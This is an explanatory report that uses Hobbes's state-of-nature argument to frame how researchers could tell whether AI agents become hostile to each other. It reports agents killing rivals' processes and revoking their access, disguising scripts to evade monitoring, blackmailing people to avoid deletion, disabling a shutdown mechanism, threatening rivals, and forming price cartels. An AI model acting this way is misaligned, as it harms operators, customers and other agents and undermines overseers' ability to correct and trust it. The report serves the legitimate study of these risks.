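# Hostility between AI agents trained on human conflict: how to judge whether it emerges

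## The question, and what Hobbes's argument says

Hostility between AI agents is behaviour in which one AI system works to stop, disable or deceive another that shares its environment. The subject has become practical because companies now run many such systems at once, on shared code and shared machines. The systems are built on language models, which learn from an enormous body of human writing, and a good deal of it is about wars, threats, feuds and betrayals. This raises an older worry, that the systems will repeat such behaviour when they deal with each other.

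Finished AI systems mostly behave well. When Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, monitored its internal use of Claude Opus 5 in 2026, it found attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to use a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. It found no malicious actions. This is a company's count for its own model, and it covers rule-breaking rather than threats, so it supports little more than the claim that the model mostly behaves well. Yet Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which copies of Claude working on one codebase killed each other's programs and disabled each other's user accounts, though nobody had told them to attack each other. The experiment was modelled on something the company had seen in real use.

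Hostility between AI agents may come from the violence in their training text, showing through their politeness. Or polite systems with conflicting orders, and nobody in charge of them, may fight regardless of what they have read. The second explanation is close to the one Hobbes gave for war among human beings in *Leviathan* (1651), so his argument is useful for telling the two apart. In this report, "Hobbesian dynamics" means sustained, uninstructed hostility among agents that arises from competition, mistrust or concern for standing where no common power restrains them.

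### From text predictor to agent

A language model is a program that computes, for any stretch of text, how likely each possible next word is. To write, it picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, the developer feeds in a vast amount of text, the program predicts what comes next, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers so that later predictions are slightly better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists the training data for two of the company's newer models as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. A program predicts the next line of an ultimatum better if it captures how ultimatums usually run, and the same is true of apologies, peace treaties and meeting minutes.

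After pretraining, a language model can continue almost any text in almost any voice. Its developer then post-trains it with examples, feedback and rewards to make it an assistant, which is a model trained to answer and help users. Anthropic says it wants its two models to be assistants whose behaviour fits the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. Researchers call the character a model is acting as its "persona", and post-training makes the helpful assistant the usual persona. The model can still take on others. For example, an assistant can generally write a blackmailer's letter for a crime novel if a user asks for one. A model's abilities therefore differ from its disposition, which is what it tends to do unprompted.

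An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps with tools. Anthropic divides its agents into a loop that calls the model and passes its requests to the right tools, a log of everything that has happened, and a closed-off workspace where the model can run code and edit files. Shapira, Sap and colleagues, in *Agents of Chaos*, gave their agents persistent memory, email accounts, chat, files and a command line. The loop makes an agent's hostility more than a matter of tone. An assistant in a chat window that writes a command to end another program has only produced text, but when an agent writes the same command, the loop runs it and the other program stops.

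### Equality, three causes of quarrel, and war as weather

Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* against the background of the English civil wars, most of which he sat out in France. In chapter 13 he works out how people would live without a government. He starts from the claim that people are roughly equal. Some are stronger than others, but the weakest can still kill the strongest, by a plot or by joining with others in the same danger. He argues, dryly, that wits are evenly distributed too, since there is no better sign of an even distribution than everyone being content with his own share. Because nobody is invulnerable, everybody can hope to get what they want by force. *The State of Nature*, a set of notes for a philosophy course at Pomona College, adds that there would be no conflict if one side were simply dominant.

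The first cause of quarrel is competition. Two people want something they cannot both have, and each tries to destroy or subdue the other. Hobbes pictures a man who has planted and built, and can expect others to arrive in force and take his crop, and perhaps his liberty or his life. The new owner is then in the same danger from the next invader.

That danger leads to the second cause, which Hobbes calls diffidence, an old word for mistrust. Anyone who expects an attack does best to strike first. He may also have to gather more power, because a few people enjoy conquest for its own sake and pursue it further than their safety requires. Someone who would have been content within modest bounds cannot hold out for long against such neighbours by defence alone.

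The third cause, glory, is concern for standing. People want others to value them as highly as they value themselves, and will fight over a word, a smile or a difference of opinion. Pomona College, drawing on an earlier chapter of *Leviathan*, interprets this as more calculated than mere touchiness, because a reputation for defending one's honour makes a person look powerful, and people who look powerful attract allies.

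All this happens only where there is no common power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes’s Moral and Political Philosophy* describes such a power as an agency with both recognised authority to settle disputes and enough force to impose its decisions. Among AI agents, a human operator, a permission system or another agent acting as arbiter could fill this role, provided the agents expect it to enforce its rules.

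The result is what Hobbes calls war, a period in which everyone knows that the others are ready to fight and has no assurance to the contrary. He compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. (Hobbes calls this readiness a "disposition", but he is describing how parties stand towards each other, whereas a model's disposition is a tendency of that model.) In such a period nobody farms, builds or trades, because nobody can count on keeping the proceeds, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

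Gregory Kavka, a philosopher quoted in *A Revised Hobbesian Argument for Conflict Among Humans* (Quintaneiro, 2023), identified a weakness in the definition. People learn from experience, so if everyone is known to be willing to fight but no fighting occurs, even the timid will eventually stop being afraid and get on with their work. The misery follows only if there is a substantial amount of actual violence. Hobbes partly concedes this when he observes that kings are always ready for war, with forts, guns and spies along their frontiers, yet their subjects' industry continues. Anyone who applies the argument to agents should therefore look separately for readiness to fight and for the damage that fighting does.

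### Why nobody has to be wicked

Hobbes anticipated the charge that he thought people were vicious, which is a common first impression of him. He points out that a man who thinks well of his neighbours still locks his doors at night, and his chests inside the house, though he knows there are laws and armed officers to avenge any injury. The man accuses nobody's nature by doing this, Hobbes argues. In *De Cive*, an earlier book, he explains that even if the wicked were fewer than the righteous, "because we cannot distinguish them" the most honest people would still have to suspect, anticipate and defend themselves.

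The course notes from Pomona College describe the problem as a game between two parties, each of whom can strike first or wait. Each cell gives the outcome's rank for you, then for the other party, with 1st as the best.

| | The other strikes | The other waits |
|---|---|---|
| **You strike** | 3rd / 3rd | 1st / 4th |
| **You wait** | 4th / 1st | 2nd / 2nd |

If the other party strikes, you do better by striking too, because you get your third choice instead of your fourth. If the other party waits, you also do better by striking, because you get your first choice instead of your second. The same is true for the other party, so both strike and get their third choice, although both would have got their second if they had both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A state resolves it by punishing whoever strikes, which changes the rankings.

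But the table is too harsh a picture of honest people, because it ranks a surprise attack on a peaceful neighbour above living in peace with him. Someone with no wish to fight would rank those the other way round, but could still have reason to strike first. Suppose peace is worth 10 to you, attacking a neighbour who would have waited is worth 8, a fight in which both strike is worth 2, and waiting while he strikes is worth −16. If *p* is the chance that he strikes, striking is worth 8 − 6*p* on average and waiting is worth 10 − 26*p*, so striking becomes the better choice once *p* passes 10%. The numbers are invented, but in general, the worse it is to be caught off guard, the less suspicion it takes to make striking worthwhile. Your neighbour is making the same calculation, and his estimate of whether you will strike includes the chance that you are frightened of him. In this version, punishment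 can prevent the fight, and so can a credible assurance that lowers *p*.

Good morals would not be enough either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hobbes* calls it naïve to think that some basic moral ideas would make the state of nature much nicer, because people would have to agree on particular cases as well as on general principles. One person might stretch his arms and another might think he is raising a musket. Without a third party they both trust, people must judge such disputes themselves, and two of them can fight to the death over a cow that each sincerely believes is his.

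Hobbes scholars disagree about how much of the conflict comes from the situation and how much from the people in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some think that people in the state of nature are short-sighted about their own interests. Others think they are perfectly rational and trapped, as in the table. A third group blames the passions, and thinks the state of nature would be peaceful if not for the pride, spite or envy of a few people, or of everyone to some degree. Quintaneiro instead disputes the premise that, without a government, nobody trusts anyone else to keep agreements. He thinks this is false of individuals, but rebuilds the argument for groups.

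### Three links, and a rival route

The worry about AI agents resembles the reading that blames the passions, with training text in the place of human nature. Written out, it is a chain of three links:

1. Conflict in the training data gives a model the ability to portray hostility.
2. That ability becomes a disposition of the finished assistant.
3. The disposition produces hostility among agents when many of them act in the same environment.

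The step from data to ability looks the most likely to hold. Human writing contains many threats and betrayals. Some come from anonymous websites, which Pomona College's *The state of nature*, another version of the course notes, gives as a real example of a state of nature. The step could still partly fail. A developer might filter out the worst material, or a model might work out how to disable a competitor from general knowledge of computers, without drawing on the history of war.

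The step from ability to disposition is much less certain. Post-training is meant to shape what a model does by default, and it may leave a model able to write the blackmailer's letter on request but very unlikely to write it otherwise. Anthropic makes the same distinction about peaceful behavior. People have spent millennia refining norms, reputation and ways of seeking redress, and in the company's view, language models have inherited the content of that history without necessarily acquiring the disposition it produced. By the same reasoning, training on accounts of war doesn't prove that a model is disposed to hostility.

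Even if an agent had a hostile disposition, it might not come into conflict with other agents. It may lack the permissions to harm them, an operator may stop it at the first attempt, or it may be hostile to people but indifferent to other agents.

On the rival account, hostility can arise without the disposition. If several agents are given tasks that cannot all be completed, they compete from the start. If each then sees its work undone by a process it cannot identify, it has grounds for treating the other as a saboteur, as Hobbes's honest man has grounds for locking his door. Copies of one model with the same permissions are about as equal as two parties can be, and each may be able to shut the others down. If there is also no operator watching and no arbiter, they lack a common power. Glory fits less well. Anthropic notes that agents enter a market with no reputation to lose and no colleague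 who remembers them, which removes most of the strategic reason to defend one's honour. Competition and diffidence could still be enough to produce hostility, even among agents that all passed their individual safety tests. Anthropic itself concludes that coordination does not arise naturally from alignment at the individual level.

Both accounts can also be partly right. A situation might start the fight while the training data supplies the methods, such as disguising one program as another. In that case the step from data to ability would hold and the step from ability to disposition would not, but the agents could behave much as they would if the whole chain held. A log of agents disabling each other therefore doesn't settle which account is right. The remedies differ. If the chain holds, the developer has to change the training data or the post-training. If the situation causes the fighting,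 the operator has to change the tasks, the permissions or the means of settling disputes, and removing every war from the training text would do little to prevent it.

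## Deciding what would count as evidence

Since more than one cause could produce the same log of agents disabling each other, an observer should decide beforehand what would count as hostility. The definition of Hobbesian dynamics comes down to four conditions that someone with the logs can check:

1. Another agent is the target, meaning that the act aims to stop, disable or deceive it.
2. Nobody instructed the harm, either by ordering an attack or by telling the agent to win at the others' expense.
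3. The reason, whether the agent states it or the observer infers it, is gain, fear or standing.
4. The target answers in kind, and the hostility continues after both sides have had a chance to stop.

The observer should also record whether any common power could have stopped the fight, because Hobbes's argument applies only to places without one. The four conditions don't distinguish agents with a hostile disposition from well-behaved agents in a bad situation.

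### Checking the target and the reason

Harm to another agent doesn't show that the agent was the target. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test of whether an outcome was intended. In its example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if the money had been certain to arrive anyway. Destroying the car was a side effect, since he would still have lit the fire if the car had been certain to burn anyway. In general, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

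Suppose an agent restarts a shared server, and this ends another agent's job. An experimenter can rerun the situation with the job already stopped. If the agent still restarts the server, it had some other reason. If it now leaves the server alone, it was probably trying to end the job. The comparison takes many reruns because a language model's behaviour varies between runs. Ward and colleagues' proof that behaviour reveals intention also assumes an agent that reliably makes the best choice, which overstates how reliable current models are.

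What the agent believed matters too. Ward and colleagues discuss the case of Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but didn't intend this death. Similarly, an agent that kills an unfamiliar process before it knows that another agent is running it doesn't intend to attack that agent. The copies of Claude that fought over one codebase started out unaware of each other, so they may not have intended their earliest kills as attacks on another agent.

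Agents usually write out some reasoning before they act, but it may not reveal why they acted. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, describes an experiment in which models' written reasoning sometimes omitted a hint that had changed their answer. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper on finding out why models misbehave, uses the reasoning only to form hypotheses, then tests them by changing the agent's environment. Because nobody can look up the true reason, its standard of evidence is agreement among several independent experiments.

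Very large logs are also hard to interpret because investigators may have to rely on AI agents to read them. In an AI-assisted commentary on an attack that OpenAI's agents made on the company Hugging Face, Rao (2026) relays a warning about this from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they gave much of it to AI agents, which often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. Rao recommends keeping behaviour, the agent's description of itself and the observer's interpretation separate. For example, "agent 2 revoked agent 1's access" would go in one column, "I am protecting my work" in another, and "diffidence" in a third.

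### How much an observation is worth

An observation supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely under that hypothesis than under a rival one. The ratio of these two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the evidence. The figures in the following example are invented.

Hostile behavior is stronger evidence of a hostile disposition when nothing in the prompt suggests it. Suppose researchers put agents in a war game whose prompt is full of generals and ultimatums. The probability that the agents act hostile is 0.9 if they are hostile by disposition and 0.8 if they only follow the script, because the script calls for hostility. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1. Now suppose an agent doing ordinary work strikes first, with nothing in the prompt to suggest it. If the probability of this is 0.3 for an agent that is hostile by disposition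 and 0.02 for one that only follows its script, the ratio is 15.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the agents are hostile by disposition, which is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying these odds by the ratio for each result gives the updated odds. The reader should then put the chance at about 11% after the war game and about 63% after the unprompted first strike. The war game barely changes the estimate, even though it produces hostility more often and is more dramatic.

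Peaceful runs are evidence too. In this example, a run without a first strike has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 / 0.98, or about 0.71, which lowers the reader's probability from 10% to about 7%. Ten such runs in a row would lower it from 10% to about 0.4%, if the runs are independent.

The ratio also depends on the rival hypothesis. An agent with no hostile disposition might still strike first out of fear. If the probability of that is 0.2, the ratio falls from 15 to 1.5. An unprompted first strike is then good evidence against script-following but poor evidence about whether a hostile disposition or fear caused it.

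### Observations in rising order of weight

1. Hostile words. Threats in a log show little more than the ability to write them.
2. A single forceful action, such as ending another agent's processes or revoking its access. This does real damage, but the agent may have made a mistake or taken the process for a leftover.
3. A first strike when contact was cheap. The agent knew about the other one and could have left it a message, but attacked without asking what it was doing.
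4. Retaliation over several rounds. By now each agent can see that something is responding to it, so ignorance is a poor explanation.
5. Defensive preparation before any attack. The agent has no damage to react to, so its preparations suggest that it expects an attack (Hobbes's diffidence).
6. The same pattern across tasks, models and developers. A quirk of one prompt or one company's training can't easily explain this.

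Two log entries that Anthropic published from the fight over the codebase help distinguish retaliation from preparation. A copy of Opus 4.6 planned to make its program report itself as a rival's, so that the rival's monitoring script would leave it alone. A copy of Opus 4.8 gave an innocuous name to a script that killed competing processes, partly to avoid commands that find programs by name. Both deceptions were aimed at other agents, but they appear to respond to measures the rivals were already using, so they belong with retaliation. Preparation also has to be directed at other agents to count, so making backups and setting passwords doesn't qualify, because both are good practice.

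The last item on the list covers two kinds of breadth, which point to different causes. Hostility is more likely to come from a model's disposition if that model is hostile across many unrelated tasks, and from the situation if many models are hostile in the same task. Anthropic's experiment fits the second case because it tested several models on one kind of task, although all were versions of Claude. By contrast, *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put pairs of agents in a simulated world where they were running out of energy and could attack or share. Only two of the seven models ever attacked, so scarcity alone wasn't enough to make a model attack.

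### What would count against hostility

Early contact is evidence against hostility, particularly if it comes before the agent has lost anything. Restraint under provocation is stronger evidence, but only if the agent had the means to retaliate, including the necessary permissions.

An agent's peaceful words should be discounted as much as its hostile ones. In another of Anthropic's log entries, a copy of Mythos Preview observed that it could revoke its rivals' administrator rights, and called this "potentially harmful to real colleagues". It then weighed that harm against an endless fight that would make the system unusable. The agent's next action is better evidence of whether it was hostile than either of these thoughts.

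Deferral to a human is strong evidence against hostility, because an agent that stops and asks for a decision is treating the human as a common power. In some of Anthropic's episodes, the agents apologised, cleaned up their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene. This counts against sustained hostility, but the earlier attacks still count as evidence for it. Agents can also stop fighting without making peace. Anthropic distinguishes a truce, in which all the agents agree to a resolution, from passivity, in which all but one refuse to continue taking part.

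### Six rival explanations

An observer who finds agents harming each other has to rule out other explanations before concluding that the agents are hostile. The table lists each of these explanations with an observation that would favour it over hostility.

| Rival explanation | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Role-play invited by the prompt | The attacks fade when the experimenter removes the drama and keeps the stakes |
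| Instructed competition | The attacks stop when the prompt no longer tells the agents to win, though the resource is as scarce as before |
| Software fault | The damage has no decision behind it in the log, or ends when someone repairs a tool or a script |
| Miscoordination | The agents stop getting in each other's way once each knows what the other is doing |
| Collusion against outsiders | The agents help each other, and the victim is a customer, a company or an evaluator |
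| Single-minded pursuit of a task | The agent treats a rival as it would any obstacle, and leaves it alone once its own work is safe |

Miscoordination can do as much damage as a fight. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal, and conflict as the same failure among agents with different goals. But the agents' goals don't always show whether a log records hostility, because agents with different goals can also get in each other's way by accident. When Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity, they flooded it with requests, up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. The flooding badly hurt everyone but didn't target anyone in particular, so it isn't by itself evidence of hostility.

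Collusion is easier to recognise, because the agents are cooperating. Anthropic ran a pricing game in which several selling agents had the same wholesale cost, and those with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Such an agreement harms customers. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) discusses three prominent incidents from the previous year, including the attack on Hugging Face. In all three, the agents worked together against outsiders. The incidents are serious, but they are weak evidence that agents become hostile to one another.

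When agents are instructed to compete, reading the prompt may not be enough to explain hostile behaviour. Anderson describes Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses, where Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist adversarial agents, and when it left that training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. The earlier model was disposed to make threats without being ordered to, at least in that setting, but the disposition probably came from a particular part of its post-training.

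Faults and confusing instructions can look like malice too. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, collects ten cases of alarming behaviour that turned out to have benign explanations. In one, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only a specified tool but disobeyed when the tool was corrupted, which looked like deliberate deception. It stopped once the instructions covered what to do if the tool failed. In another, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down. They stopped once researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the maths. A similar check for a fight between agents would be to tell each one that leaving the others' work intact takes priority over its own task, and see whether the fight stops.

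Single-minded pursuit of a task is the hardest of the six to separate from hostility, because competition in Hobbes's sense also consists of removing whoever is in the way of what you want. Ward and colleagues give the example of a coffee-fetching robot that intends to resist being switched off, but only because it couldn't fetch the coffee otherwise. An agent could intend to disable a rival for the same kind of reason, without any animosity towards it.

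One way to tell them apart is to replace the rival with a scheduled script that undoes the agent's work just as often. If the agent responds to the script as it did to the rival, it is clearing an obstacle, but if it uses disguises and pre-emptive lockouts only when another agent is present, it is acting on what it expects the rival to do, as Hobbes's argument requires. A model's behavior can depend heavily on who the other party is. According to the Alignment Forum post, Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated egregiously in puzzle environments, but most of the cheating went away when it played against a human.

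### When the experimenter writes the story

Some critics think most dramatic stories about AI reflect the experimenters' set-up, because language models play roles. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot keeps playing whatever character its prompt and the conversation have established. The rogue AI that attacks humans to protect itself is a familiar figure in science fiction, so a suitable prompt will lead a model to play it. Shanahan and his colleagues were writing about models before post-training, and say it is unclear how well their account fits models that have been through it.

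Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts to teach language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s. The psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed videos of his chimp Nim and found that the researchers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Summerfield and colleagues argue that many AI researchers similarly write a fictional scenario that encourages an unethical act, then report that the model committed it. How a model acts in a fictional role doesn't show how it would act outside that role. They suggest repeating such experiments with a harmless story. For example, a model told to recommend one dessert but given information that another is better may waver between them in the same way that other researchers have reported as resistance to being shut down.

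The critics have good examples. In one widely told story, GPT-4 tricked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people, into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* reports from the transcripts that researchers had told the model to hire a human, told it that it had a TaskRabbit account, and given it a false name and a credit card. The Alignment Forum post cites an experiment by Hopman and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it. The blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18% when they removed one instruction, which told the model to analyse its situation and what this implied for its ability to continue pursuing its goals. The prompt evidently explains most of the behaviour, but 18% is still a high rate.

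Changing the framing doesn't always give such a clear answer. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials with the default prompt and 16.7% when the prompt called the situation a game. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in 50% either way. These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, so there may have been as few as six trials of each kind. Even if the drop for GPT-4o is real, it shows only that the model is sensitive to framing. The default prompt may have led it to act out a survival story, or the model may attack when it believes the stakes are real.

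The objection applies less strongly to the fight over the codebase. Anthropic gave the agents an ordinary programming job and mentions no villain or threat of deletion in its account. The researchers created the conflict by giving each agent a different target language, but the agents turned to sabotage on their own. They could still have taken the exercise for a test. In one of the ten cases on the Alignment Forum, Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated its environment as a puzzle to solve by unconventional means or as a simulation without consequences.

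The reply to the critics is that harmful actions matter whatever their inner cause. Shanahan and colleagues themselves argue that if an agent can send email or reach a bank account, someone who loses real money to it will find little comfort in learning that it was playing a role. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, one of the sceptics Quanta Magazine interviewed, agrees that systems with such access could have catastrophic effects even if they are only role-playing. Summerfield and colleagues accept that the mere capability to do harm creates a risk, but consider it "of a different order", because a fully compliant model will do as it is told.

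An operator whose agents are locking each other out of a live system has to stop them before finding out why they did it. But the cause still matters, because the right precaution depends on it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* points out that if a model did damage out of confusion, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough, whereas a model that meant to subvert its overseers will find a way round the filter. If the cause is role-play, rewriting the prompt may be enough, but only when one operator writes the prompts for all the agents involved, which isn't the case when agents from different companies meet.

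## What conflict in the training data contributes

The training text is harder to change than the other possible causes of hostility between agents, because a developer may have to retrain the model from the beginning. It is also the cause people tend to suspect first, since the text includes accounts of most of the wars in history. What a model learns from these accounts is mainly an ability to continue many kinds of text. Several groups of researchers have changed the training text and measured the model's behavior to find out how much of that ability turns into a disposition.

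### Predicting threats and apologies

A model learns in pretraining what text tends to follow a given context. If a document contains "If the money isn't here by noon" and goes on to a threat, training on it makes threats a little more likely after similar openings. Likewise, a document that follows "I've been thinking about what I said last night" with an apology makes apologies a little more likely after openings like that one. Neither document does much to make the model threatening or apologetic in general.

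To predict text well, a model needs to represent who the writers are and what they want, as well as the phrases they use. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave a base model, one that has only been pretrained, the start of a story about Linda, who wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he is secretly seeking himself. In the finished story, David gives her a lukewarm reference. This is competition in Hobbes's sense, and a model can't continue such a story well without some representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

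A base model has no character of its own. According to Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, if you ask one for the capital of France, it may reply with a list of similar questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. But it is very good at inferring who wrote a text. When the site's reporter gave 143 words of a colleague's article to the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it identified the colleague as the author, although the article was newer than the model. A model that can do this can presumably also distinguish a blackmailer's writing from a mediator's, and write as either one.

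### Many characters, selected by context

Marks and his co-authors build a general account from this, in which pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional villains and fictional robots. Post-training then selects one of them, the assistant, and refines it. Shanahan and his colleagues' role-play account is an earlier version of this idea.

A little probability makes the difference between ability and disposition clearer. On this account, the chance that a model's next message is a threat is roughly

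P(threat | context) = Σ P(character | context) × P(threat | character, context),

where the sum runs over all the characters who might be speaking. Suppose a villain's next message is a threat half the time, and a helpful assistant's is a threat one time in a million. (These numbers are invented.) If the context leaves a 0.1% chance that the speaker is a villain, the model makes a threat about once in 2,000 messages. If the context raises that chance to 90%, it makes a threat 45% of the time. The model's ability to write threats is the same in both cases. For a hostile disposition, the whole sum would have to be high in ordinary contexts, where nobody has asked for a villain.

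Context can also shift the character of a finished assistant. In February 2024 a Reddit user told Microsoft's Copilot that he didn't like its new name, SupremacyAGI, or being legally required to worship it. Copilot accepted the premise and declared itself his superior. According to Understanding AI, it told another user that disobedience would bring "pain, torture, and death". One strange paragraph was enough to produce replies that an ordinary request for help would not have. Microsoft fixed the problem within days.

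Other evidence also supports the persona account. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with an unfinished sentence about not revealing "my secret goal of", the model completed it with making paperclips. Paperclips are a stock example in stories about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training would encourage that goal. They also cite Lu and colleagues, who found a pattern of internal activity that tracks how far a model is acting as an assistant. The same pattern exists in the models before post-training, where it seems to represent helpful, professional human characters. However, patterns carried over from pretraining may be the easiest for researchers to interpret, which would make the account look better supported than it is. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the account explains.

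If the account is roughly right, it applies to peaceful behaviour as well. The training text contains contracts, court judgments, ceasefire terms and letters of apology. It also contains many exchanges in which programmers discover that someone has overwritten their work and sort it out in a few messages. An agent whose files keep disappearing could therefore act like a character in a thriller and suspect sabotage, or act like a programmer in a support thread and trace the problem to a clean-up script. Its response would depend on which kind of text the situation resembles and which character post-training has made the usual one, so you couldn't predict it by counting the wars in the training text.

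### Changing the text about AI

The most direct way to find out what the text contributes is to change it and train again. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One version got ordinary web text. For another, they removed almost everything about AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-humans, which took out 9.3% of the main pretraining text. The other two got ordinary text plus a small share, about 1%, of synthetic documents written by other language models. These documents showed AIs in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one version and well for the other.

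They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of questions, each describing a scenario with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The second choice is "misaligned", meaning it goes against what the developers intend. One set of questions came from articles. The synthetic documents covered the same situations as this set, with close to 3,000 documents of each kind per question. The other set came from textbooks, and no synthetic documents covered it.

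| Text in pretraining | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The paper's subtitle refers to "self-fulfilling (mis)alignment", the idea that a model trained on enough text about AIs misbehaving will misbehave. The evidence that such text makes models worse is weaker than the evidence that text about well-behaved AI makes them better. Random choice between two options would pick the misaligned one 50% of the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% only brings the model to about chance. The rise also disappears on the textbook questions. Adding text about well-behaved AI, by contrast, has a large effect that carries over to situations the documents didn't cover.

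Removing the text about AI gave better evidence of harm, cutting misaligned choices on the textbook questions from 40% to 22%. But the filter removed neutral and favourable text about AI along with the unfavourable, so misaligned choices may have fallen because the filtered model had learned too little about AI to infer why a machine would avoid shutdown or seek power.

Some of these differences survived post-training. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra stories of bad AI was also less misaligned after post-training than the ordinary-text model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target, though they report that other ways of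 adding the stories had lasting bad effects.

The models are far smaller than current ones, and the team lacked the resources to train each version several times to see how much the results vary by chance. More importantly for hostility between agents, the experiment changed only the training text about AI and kept all the text about human wars and feuds. The questions also tested what a single model would choose, with no other agent to respond.

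### Adding hostile human text

The closest thing to an experiment on human hostility used posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on a fixed amount of clean web text and added 4chan posts in steps, from none up to 25% of the total. They trained each mixture twice. As the share of 4chan posts rose, the base model's output became more toxic, as you would expect from a program that predicts text.

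They then tried to make the models less toxic, either by telling them to be respectful or by steering. To steer a model, researchers find a direction in its internal activity that corresponds to a concept, such as toxicity, and push the activity away from it as the model generates text. With steering, models trained on more 4chan data became less toxic than those trained on none, but only up to a point, after which more 4chan data made the steered models more toxic again.

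The proposed explanation is that a model has fewer internal dimensions than concepts to represent, so the directions for different concepts overlap. Li and colleagues measure a concept's overlap as its largest absolute cosine similarity with any other concept, which is 0 if it is at right angles to all of them and 1 if it coincides with one. In a toy model with twelve concepts in four dimensions, a concept overlapped most when it was rare in the training data, and the overlap fell as examples were added. On this account, if toxicity is rare in the text, its direction overlaps with those of unrelated concepts, and suppressing it damages them as well. More examples reduce the overlap, which makes toxicity easier to suppress.

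Other work on filtering has had similar results. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing text related to biological weapons from pretraining created a safeguard that was hard to undo. Removing toxic text did not protect as reliably against later attempts to retrain the model for harm. One speculative explanation for the difference is that a model can't use technical knowledge it lacks, but may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

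4chan posts are still a poor stand-in for human conflict, because they are abusive but contain little of the history of war. Li and his colleagues also measured offensive language rather than attacks. No published study appears to have varied the amount of human conflict in general in the training data while holding the rest of the text fixed. That would require pretraining matched models with and without accounts of war, feuds and threats, putting both through the same post-training, and then giving them tools and conflicting tasks in a shared environment. Without such a study, nobody can say how much of the hostility between agents, if any, comes from the human conflict in their training text.

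### Narrow training that spreads

Other experiments leave pretraining unchanged and add a short period of training afterwards, called fine-tuning. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on examples in which the assistant writes code with security holes. The models then behaved badly on unrelated questions. When asked for a wish, one responded with a wish to destroy the world with fires, floods and earthquakes. Models fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code that a user had requested for teaching purposes, still behaved normally. Researchers call the spread from a narrow fault to generally malicious behavior "emergent misalignment".

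One explanation, the persona account, is that examples of an assistant planting security holes unasked are evidence that the speaker is some character other than a helpful assistant, perhaps a malicious or sarcastic one. Training on these examples makes that character more likely in every context. If a user has asked for the holes as a teaching aid, a helpful assistant would provide them, so training on those examples doesn't change the character.

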